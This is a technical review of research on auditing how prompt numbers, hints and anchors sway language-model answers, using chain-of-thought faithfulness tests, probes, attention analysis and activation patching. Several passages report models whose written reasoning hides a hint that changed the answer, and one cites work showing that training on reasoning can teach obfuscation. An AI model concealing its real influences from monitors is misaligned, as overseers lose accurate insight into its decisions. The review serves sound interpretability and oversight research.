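In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a sentence attributing one of the answers to a Stanford professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Some researchers regard a model's failure to mention an influence on its answer as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, though others dispute this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never acknowledges the hint. The hint affects the answer without passing through the written reasoning, so the reasoning gives a false impression of transparency. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that a model can appear faithful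 and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. Jia and colleagues looked at cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer to a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as judged by four large models.

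Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that the hint appeared far less often in the reasoning of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. When these models switched their answers, the hint was missing from at least 80% of the reasoning texts, and from almost all of them when it was metadata or a mark beside the answer. For two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the share without the hint was still high but fell to 65% in some cases.

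Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless dispute the usual conclusion. They argue that a model's computation is spread across a large network, so any short account of it must leave things out. They say such an account may be incomplete without being false. They support this with several experiments.

They first replaced each silent text with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. The text therefore often affected the answer, but a text such as "so about 342" can do that without revealing anything about the hint.

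Zaman and Srivastava then generated 128 texts for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ texts would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and $k$ = 16, the probability was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. With the other hints, it hardly rose as $k$ grew. They interpret a rise with $k$ as a sign that the stated reasoning is incomplete, which they attribute partly to tight limits on length.

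The rise is weak evidence for that. They sampled more texts, not longer ones, so the experiment didn't test length limits. The probability that at least one of $k$ texts mentions the hint also rises with $k$ whenever a single text has any chance of mentioning it. If that chance is 13% for every question, the probability for 16 texts is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. Someone who reads only one text would still miss the hint 87% of the time. A flat curve needs no special explanation either, since a chance near zero would produce one.

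Their strongest evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect into direct and indirect parts, as in the flat example but with the probability of the hinted answer in place of the estimate. The professor's hint had a significant indirect effect through the silent texts for all three small models on all three question sets. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, and smaller on two for Gemma. The metadata hint, which openly gave the answer away, acted mostly directly, while the marks acted mostly through the text.

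These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that silent reasoning is only a justification added afterwards. If a text ends with the hinted answer, moving it to a prompt without the hint will raise that answer's probability, even if the model had chosen the answer before writing any of the text.

The judge that decided which texts did not mention the hint also made many mistakes. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it classified as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of those that did. If these figures come from one sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the hint, including about one in eight of those the judge classified as not mentioning it. A judge that always answered "no" would then have agreed with the humans 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on texts that contained none of the hint's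 words, and their findings held.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zaman and Srivastava show that a text can help produce the answer without mentioning the hint. Their critics want to know whether a reader could discover the hint's influence, so they see an unmentioned hint as a problem whether or not it acts through the text. An auditor looking for hidden reference points has the same concern, because a guess that affects the valuation through the text is still hidden if nothing in the text shows its influence.

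Another result from Jia and colleagues suggests that disclosing a hint and relying on the written reasoning are separate properties. Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but its answers changed less when it was blocked from accessing its own reasoning. Jia and colleagues treat this as a defect in the measure, but it may also be a real difference between the models.

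### Where a hint acts

Macar and colleagues looked for where in a model's reasoning a hint has its effect. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each multiple-choice question in a set 100 times, with and without a professor's hint toward a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one of the model's texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

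They then removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of that text, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model finished the reasoning 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

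Part of this pattern would appear without any hint, because the chosen texts all ended in the hinted answer, and a text that ends in answer B will usually favour B more and more as it goes on. Texts that reached the same answer without a hint would have been a good comparison. The count of the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, avoids this problem because it covers all the texts. The word appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

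An anchor could influence a valuation in the same way. After a high guess, the model's stated reasoning might include the balcony and the new kitchen, and after a low one, the noisy street. Every sentence would be true and relevant, but the guess would not appear. This resembles Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. The auditor can detect it only by comparing many texts written with high and low guesses and counting how often each feature of the flat appears in each group.

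### How often the reasoning mentions an anchor

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a hint either changes the answer or doesn't. A numerical estimate may depend a little on a dozen figures, and no explanation could reasonably list them all. An auditor therefore needs a threshold for which figures the reasoning should mention. In the flat example, the threshold might include any number that would move the estimate by at least 10 if it changed by 50. The guess would meet this threshold because it would move the estimate by 20, but the listing price and the earlier estimate would not.

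Huang and colleagues had a language model check whether DeepSeek-R1's reasoning explicitly mentioned the anchor in their benchmark questions. The reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had little effect. They suggest that reasoning dilutes the anchor's influence by bringing in other information.

How often a model mentions a number can't establish that mentioning it influences the model's judgment. A model may mention a number in order to reject it, as in "the 514 notifications are irrelevant". It may also be more likely to mention a number that already strongly influences its judgment, in which case the influence causes the mention.

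Pooling different types of questions can also make a model seem more likely to mention the anchor when it is anchored, even if the two are unrelated within each type. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 comparison questions and 6 of the 40 questions with an irrelevant number. Suppose it mentioned the anchor in 90% of the comparison questions and 20% of the others, regardless of whether the anchor had any effect. The pooled mention rate would then be 73% for anchored questions and 58% for the rest.

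A very high mention rate can be useless for the same reason. If the flat model always writes "I considered your guess", it writes this for a guess of 380, which it uses, and for a guess of 600, which it ignores. The auditor has to check the model's claims both when the number matters and when it doesn't.

### Training models to disclose influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built that check into a training method. A model answers a question twice, once with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and once without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence more accurately. Training then makes the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely.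 The method aims only to make the reasoning show when the model relies on the cue, so the model may still rely on it.

They score the simulator with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator labels as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. If every explanation from the flat model stated that it had used the guess, and the simulator therefore labeled every answer as influenced, recall would be 100% but specificity would be 0%, so the score would be zero.

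Training raised this score by about 35 points, and worked better than describing the test to the model or having it reason for longer. But the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The models seem to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence.

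The idea suits numerical estimates well. An auditor could show a reader the reasoning behind the valuation of 342 and ask what the model would answer if the guess rose from 380 to 430. The reader could work out 362 if the reasoning included "I gave the guess a weight of about 0.4", but could tell only that the estimate would probably rise if it included "I took the guess into account". The auditor could then see how much the reasoning reveals by comparing these predictions with those of a reader who sees only the 342.

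Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward but not the reward itself. In the version that worked best overall, only the reasoning part of the text directly updates the model's parameters, which discourages shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems, each given with a number that "a Stanford professor guessed", which was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model copied wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. With all four modified methods, it mentioned them much more often.

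The researchers counted the reasoning as mentioning the hint whenever the hint's value appeared in it. When a model copies the hint, that value is also its answer, so reasoning that only states the answer counts too. They therefore ran a second test, changing the hint only in the prompt or only in the reasoning and measuring which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had more influence than the reasoning. With three of the four modified methods, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

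The improvement also carried over to hints that the model hadn't met in training. Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints added. The model followed these hints about equally often after ordinary training and after the modified method. But it explicitly acknowledged them less often as ordinary training went on, while the rate stayed stable with the modified method, so a reader had a better chance of noticing that a hint had misled the model.

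Training could also make influences harder to see. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning because this could encourage deception, citing *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). For example, penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut might teach a model to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Hase and Potts's method also trains the reasoning, but it compares the text with what the model does when the cue is absent, so the model doesn't benefit from simply leaving the cue out.

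### Asking a model for its weights

An auditor can also ask a model directly how much weight it gives each number, but a plausible reply may be a guess. The reply could name the listing price as the main influence based on general knowledge of how valuers work, whether or not the model relied mostly on that price.

Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on choices generated from random weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and gave each a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights, so the models had to learn them from the choices.

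The researchers had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights the models were applying. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported their weights without making a choice, so they couldn't infer the weights from their own answers. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with those the models applied.

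| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with planted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' near-zero correlations show that common sense wasn't enough to guess the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Similar training raised the correlation for choices where the researchers had planted no weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

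When the models learned to make the choices, they may also have learned to describe the matching preferences. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspected their own workings. An auditor can use accurate reports in either case, but a model that only learned a description might keep giving it after its behaviour changed.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct weights. If the flat model reported weights of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.02 instead of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, the correlation would be perfect, but those weights would imply that raising the guess by 50 adds 4 to the valuation, when it really adds 20. The reported weights also can't represent a cut-off like the one in the flat rule.

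People's insight into their own judgments is partial too. The highest correlation between reported and actual weights that Plunkett and colleagues found in research on people was about 0.80, close to what the models achieved after training. Other studies found much less insight, and people seem especially bad at noticing anchors. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, most students who had seen an irrelevant number denied that it had affected them. Chen and colleagues, who compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot answers, cite Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people describe what they think ought to have influenced them, so their reports are accurate for obvious influences and inaccurate for surprising ones.

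Chen and colleagues' results show that the match also depends on what the researcher measures. People who said they valued a quality such as factuality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on a text measure meant to capture it. However, people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

Specific questions may also work better with models. An auditor can ask how much the valuation would change if the user's guess were 50 higher, rather than how important the guess was, then raise the guess by 50 and compare the model's answer with the actual shift of 20.

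## Reading the number from internal states and attention

A model's written reasoning may leave out a number in the prompt that affected its estimate, but that number must still have affected the model's internal computation. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model, record that computation and look for the number in it.

The computation takes place in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token in the prompt, each layer computes a list of several thousand values, called activations. Layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is a weighted average:

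$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of values that the head computes from the activations at position $j$. The model produces the first token of its answer from the activations at the last position of the prompt, so a user's guess can affect that token only if attention carries information about the guess to that position, directly or through positions in between.

### Training a probe

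A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from activations. Suppose the flat model has layers like these, and the auditor wants to know where they encode the user's guess. The auditor writes 1,000 versions of the conversation with different guesses, runs the model on each, and stores the activations $h$ from one layer at one position. On 800 of the conversations, the auditor fits

$$\hat{U} = a \cdot h + b$$

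and then checks how well the formula predicts the guess in the other 200. Repeating this for every layer shows where the guess is easiest to read.

The held-out conversations are essential because a probe has enough coefficients to fit noise in its training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) fitted probes with 4,096 inputs to 4,500 number sequences and tested them on another 500. A regression of that size on pure noise would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.91 on its training data.

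Probes can read numbers quite precisely. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) predicted the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The median error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. But a probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation ($R^2$ = 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34). A probe trained on both exceeded 0.998. An auditor's probe trained on "380" may therefore not work on "€380k".

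### Three controls

As a first control, the auditor shuffles the labels, reassigning the guesses at random among the conversations, and retrains the probe. If the probe still seems to predict the guesses, something is wrong with the procedure. For example, the auditor may have tested the probe on the same conversations used to fit it.

Next, the auditor can hold out whole values, testing the probe on numbers it never saw in training. If 360, 380 and 400 all appear in both training and test conversations, a flexible probe can learn a separate pattern for each, even if the activations don't represent size. Training without 380 and then testing on it rules this out. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used this approach on models that have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, and the probes recovered held-out integers with very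 high accuracy.

The third control is to test how much a simple classifier can predict from the text alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 73%, and the probe reached 90%. Word frequencies alone were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing.

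Even a perfect probe for a number written in the prompt shows only that the model hasn't discarded the number by that layer, since a one-line program can find "380" in the text every time. A more interesting target would be whether the guess is within 100 of the listing price. A single cut-off on a weighted sum of the two prices can't determine this, because a guess can be too high or too low. If a linear probe can read the answer from the activations, the model has probably made the comparison itself.

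Correlated numbers make probe results misleading, as they do regression results. If every user guesses 20 below the listing price, a probe can appear to read the guess perfectly when it is only reading the listing price and subtracting 20. The auditor has to vary the two independently. *Excess Separability* (2026) also points out that a failed probe is weak evidence that a number is missing, because it shows only that a linear formula can't recover the number at that place.

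### Encoded but not used

Under the flat rule, a guess of 600 has no effect on the valuation when the listing price is 400. But a model that follows this rule has to compare the two numbers first, so a probe could probably still detect the 600 somewhere in its layers. Detecting it would not show the auditor whether the guess affected the valuation.

Even when the model uses the guess, a probe at the last position may be reading the finished estimate instead. With the listing price at 400 and the earlier estimate at 300, the rule reduces to $E = 190 + 0.40U$, so the guess of 380 can be recovered from anything that contains the estimate of 342. The auditor can avoid this by varying the listing price and the earlier estimate too.

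Yuchi and colleagues found a large gap between what models encode and what they answer. They asked which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. In seven open models, a probe picked the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9% of cases, while the models' own answers were right in only 50 to 70%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they trained on labelled comparisons while the models saw one worked example. After fine-tuning on the task, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy.

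*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task with competing values. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times as often as chance.

Showing that a model doesn't use a quantity it encodes requires an intervention. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting that information from the activations had almost no effect. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. But further tests suggested that the nesting information helps direct that link, so a model can apparently use an encoded quantity even when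 deleting it from one place has little effect.

The auditor can't find this out by inspecting the probe either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that classified statements as true or false, and found that the features closest to the probe's direction aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers.

### Numbers printed on images

In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) used probes to study anchoring. Six models that accept images rated the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. Shalankin then printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each picture, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and had the models rate it again.

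The share of variance in ratings explained by the printed number ranged from 18% (Gemma-4-E4B) to 77% (Qwen3-VL-8B). Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the printed number whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. For MiniCPM-V-4, a printed 0 lowered the average rating by 1.93 and a printed 8 raised it by 1.04, which gives an anchoring index of 2.97/8, or 0.37.

"Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, though, and a model that answers 8 may just be following it. Shalankin tried other wordings on three models. "Another person rated this 8/10" generally had the weakest effect of the four wordings but still moved the ratings, so instruction-following doesn't fully explain the effect. A bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

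Shalankin then trained two kinds of probe on each layer of five of the models. One identified which of the six numbers was on the image, and the other predicted a rating from the activations for the clean image. No human ratings were available, so "quality" here means the score a model gives, not how good the picture is.

| Model | Layer where accuracy for the number levels off | Best layer for predicting the rating | $R^2$ for the rating |
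|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 12 | 16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14 | 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12 | 29 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 34 | 34 | 0.85 |

Shalankin concludes that in all five models the rating becomes most predictable at a deeper layer than the number does. The table shows this for only four, because the two layers are the same in Gemma-3-4b. The layer where accuracy "levels off", given in the first column, can also depend on just a few images. Gemma-3-4b's probe was already right 98.3% of the time at layer 12 and reached 99.95% at layer 34, which is two errors on 4,200 images.

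Shalankin's probe identified the number almost perfectly in every model, including Gemma-4-E4B (99.98%), whose ratings moved least. Shalankin doesn't stress this result, but it is the more useful one, because it means an auditor can read the anchor from a model's activations and still know very little about how strongly the anchor affects that model.

Shalankin describes the evidence as causal, which is correct for the ratings. For three models, the study compared each image with and without the printed text, so the text must have caused the shift. Comparing the six numbers with one another separates the effect of the number from the effect of covering part of the scene with a white label. But this method changes only the input, as a counterfactual prompt does. Shalankin never changed the activations, and the rating probes used only clean images, so the study doesn't show that the layers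 in the table play any part in the anchoring.

The abstract's claim that the anchor's effect is 2.5 times that of severe image degradation also needs correcting. It is based on average shifts of 2.09 for the anchor and 0.85 for degradation. The 0.85 must include much milder damage, because the heaviest blur alone lowered ratings by 2.15, slightly more than the anchor's average shift.

### What a model represents and how it answers

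Laubrock studied the gap between probes and answers in more detail, using judgments with known correct answers. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model had a base version and a post-trained version. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Laubrock measured how well a score separates AI text from human text with $d'$, a statistic from signal detection theory. It is 0 at chance and negative if human text tends to get the higher "AI" score. At a $d'$ of 1.35, a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text about 83% of the time. For the models' answers, the score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human".

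| Texts | Probes (median) | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

With shuffled labels, the probes fell to chance. But a classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well as the typical probe, with a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The probes had therefore picked up ordinary clues in the wording that were still present in the activations, rather than any deep concept of authorship. The model made poor use of these clues in its answers.

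Laubrock ran a lens model analysis of the chat messages, with 34 text properties as cues, to see which cues the answers followed. The matching term $G$, which is positive when a judge weights the cues in the right direction, was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the post-trained models. These models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but in these messages the AI used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. For the probes, $G$ was between 0.69 and 0.78. Laubrock notes that this is expected because the probes had learned from the correct labels. It doesn't mean that the model had the right cue weights but didn't use them.

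Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop across the model families was 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). But post-training improved the answers on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on the base models separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, while the answers from the base version of Apertus, one of the six models, tended to rank false statements above true ones ($d'$ = −0.88). After post-training, Apertus's answers also separated them perfectly.

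Post-training seems to change mostly how the model gets from its representation of the text to an answer. A probe trained on a base model worked almost as well on the post-trained version at the text positions. At the last position, where the answer forms, its $d'$ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Swapping activations between the two versions broadly supported this, although in some models the lower layers' representation of the text had also changed.

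Laubrock also tested whether training examples can set the direction of the answers. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to a base model's training raised $d'$ on the newspaper segments to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chat messages, $d'$ fell to −0.58, which is below chance. A probe trained on news also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, so the model had apparently learned clues that work for news but not for chat.

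### From judging texts to estimating numbers

One part of Laubrock's study does put a number in the prompt, stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI. Someone who takes this as the prior probability should raise the log-odds of "AI" by $\ln 16$, or 2.77, from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93.

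In OLMo 2, with a second wording, the log-odds increased by 1.35 before post-training and 4.37 after. For a text that otherwise looked equally likely to be either, the probability of "AI" would rise from 34% to 66% in the base model and from 10% to 90% in the post-trained one, instead of from 20% to 80%. But post-training also made this model's answers more extreme overall. Relative to how much its log-odds varied between texts, the stated percentage had about the same influence as before (2.5 and 2.4 standard deviations).

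This is close to the auditor's problem, because it compares the weight a model gives a stated number with the weight it should give. It also suggests that an auditor can't assume a weight found in a base model holds for the assistant built on it, or that a weight found with one wording holds for another.

The other results are more useful as a method for studying flat valuations than as a prediction about them. An auditor could train a probe to predict actual sale prices from the model's activations. If the probe were more accurate than the model's own valuations, the model would be failing to use information it had encoded. The auditor could then compare how heavily the listing price and the guess weigh in the valuations with how heavily they weigh in the sale prices. It is unclear whether post-training makes valuations better or worse, since it improved one of the judgments Laubrock studied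 and worsened another.

### What attention weights can show

Attention weights are a seemingly more direct but incomplete guide to which earlier positions a head draws on, because the head's output also depends on the values $v_j$. A large weight on a small $v_j$ contributes little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions.

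Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention that small models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%, and found no consistent effect on the models' predictions. The increase was small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in one model. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The experiment is therefore a reason not to treat attention as influence, but it doesn't show that attention is unimportant.

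### Ten "anchoring heads"

武並, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind anchoring. Their Japanese paper from Kyoto University, *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), reuses the price negotiations of Takenami and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-32B as both buyer and seller.

For each of the model's 2,560 heads, they measured how much more attention the head gave to the seller's opening price than to the buyer's target price, averaged over the conversation:

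$$P = \text{attention to the seller's price} - \text{attention to the buyer's target}$$

They computed $P$ in negotiations where the seller had instructions to use anchoring, once with a warning to the buyer about this tactic and once without. The heads' scores were the average differences

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{no warning}} - P_{\text{warning}}$$

and the ten highest-scoring heads became the "anchoring heads". The researchers then damped these heads in the buyer by multiplying their output weights by 0.01.

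The outcome measure is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the most it was willing to pay. Negative averages mean that buyers typically went over their limit. The table shows the results for 130 new scenarios.

| Buyer | Ordinary negotiation | Seller uses anchoring | Anchoring, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads damped | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
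| Ten "anchoring heads" damped | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

武並 and colleagues conclude that these heads cause the anchoring effect, because damping them improved the buyer's result under anchoring by 0.13 and damping random heads did not. But damping these heads also improved the buyer's result in ordinary negotiations by 0.06. The difference between the first two columns shows how much the seller's tactic hurts the buyer, and it fell from 0.46 to 0.39. So only 0.07 of the improvement is specific to anchoring, and the rest could come from a buyer that bargains harder in general.

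Even the 0.13 is uncertain. The standard deviations are about 0.6, so if the negotiations were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.27. For the 0.07, it would run from about −0.14 to 0.28. All the buyers faced the same scenarios, so a paired analysis would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. Even then, the 0.07 difference would be significant only if the results for each scenario had a correlation of at least about 0.9 across conditions.

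The researchers' method of choosing heads is a separate problem, because a head can score highly just by attending to the warning. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the seller's price, 0.10 to the target and 0.60 to everything else. If the warning then receives 0.40 of its attention and the rest shrinks in proportion, the seller's price gets 0.18 and the target 0.06. $P$ falls from 0.20 to 0.12, which raises the head's score, although the head still gives the seller's price three times as much attention as the target.

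The random heads are also a weak control, because there was only one set of ten, all from layer 7 or later, while three of the "anchoring heads" are in layers 1 to 3. The researchers chose how many heads to damp, and how strongly, by picking the settings that gave the buyer the best result under anchoring in 64 other scenarios. That favours any change that makes the buyer tougher. Damping hardly changed scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation, so it didn't damage the model overall, but those tests don't measure how readily a buyer makes concessions.

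A better test would compare the buyer's first counter-offers to different opening prices, with and without the damping. Suppose raising the opening price by 100 normally raises the counter-offer by 40, but only by 20 with the ten heads damped. The heads would then account for about half of the counter-offer's dependence on the opening price. If damping instead lowered the counter-offer by the same amount at every opening price, it would have made the buyer tougher without reducing the anchoring.

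## Intervening on internal states to trace the route

A probe can detect a guess that has no effect on the valuation. So to find out whether the model uses what it encodes at a particular place, an auditor has to change the activations there and see whether the answer changes. Damping a component, as in the study of "anchoring heads", weakens everything it does. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activations with those from another run in which the component was working normally.

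### A clean, a corrupted and a restored run

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads one prompt and the auditor stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads a prompt in which some key information is different.
3. In the restored run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the auditor replaces the activations at one place with the stored ones.

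Suppose the user guesses 380 in the clean prompt and 430 in the corrupted one, so the valuations are 342 and 362. If restoring one attention head lowers the valuation from 362 to 357, that head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the two valuations. Repeating this for every component and position shows where in the model the guess affects the valuation.

Part of that map is predictable. At the input, the two prompts differ only at the guess's position, so restoring that position returns the valuation to 342. After the last layer, restoring the same position changes nothing, because attention has already carried information about the guess to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The guess's position therefore loses importance with depth in any model that uses the guess, however complex the later computation is.

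Researchers often measure the effect with a logit difference. If a model chooses between a correct answer and one that matches the anchor, the score is

$$m = \text{logit}(y_{\text{correct}}) - \text{logit}(y_{\text{anchor}})$$

and the share of the effect that a patch restores is

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the score is 3 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the restored run, restoration recovers (1.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.25 of the lost score. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the logit difference rather than the probability of the correct answer, because the probability can miss components that work against that answer.

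The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose the corrupted prompt hides the guess, and two heads each carry it to the last position, but the model needs only one. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back the whole effect, while corrupting either head in the clean run changes nothing, so the same head looks sufficient in one test and irrelevant in the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two directions measure different quantities whenever a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. The correlation between the two directions' rankings of attention heads was 0.996 for a GPT-2 task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but as low as 0.10 to 0.15 in larger GPT-2 models when the prompts differed more. The disagreement should therefore be fairly small when only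 a single number changes between prompts.

### Is anchoring shallow?

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to trace anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From the benchmark questions on which this model was anchored, they picked ten at random, six with a comparison and four with an irrelevant number. They corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the activations with which the model first represents each token. They then restored attention modules and feed-forward modules, which process each position separately, and measured how far this brought back the original probabilities for the next token:

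$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first.

On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect in the attention modules, but not clearly a larger one than the words naming the question's subject. In the feed-forward modules, they had less effect than the subject words. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. Irrelevant numbers also had less effect than the question's subject. The anchor tokens had an effect almost only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is combining tokens into words and phrases.

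The fading of the anchor tokens is weak evidence for this, because any number that influences the answer would fade at its own position. Following the anchor further would require restoring the last position layer by layer, but the published maps have no separate row for that position.

The type of corruption is also a problem, because the noise covered the question's subject as well as the anchor, and the clean run already contained the anchor. A token therefore scored highly if it helped the model give its usual answer, whether or not it pulled that answer toward the anchor. Swapping an anchor of 2,500 for one of 1,500 would have isolated the pull. Zhang and Nanda found that noise and word swaps can highlight different parts of a model. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swaps. They suspect that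 noise disrupts the model's normal workings and recommend swaps, but they don't dismiss all results from noise.

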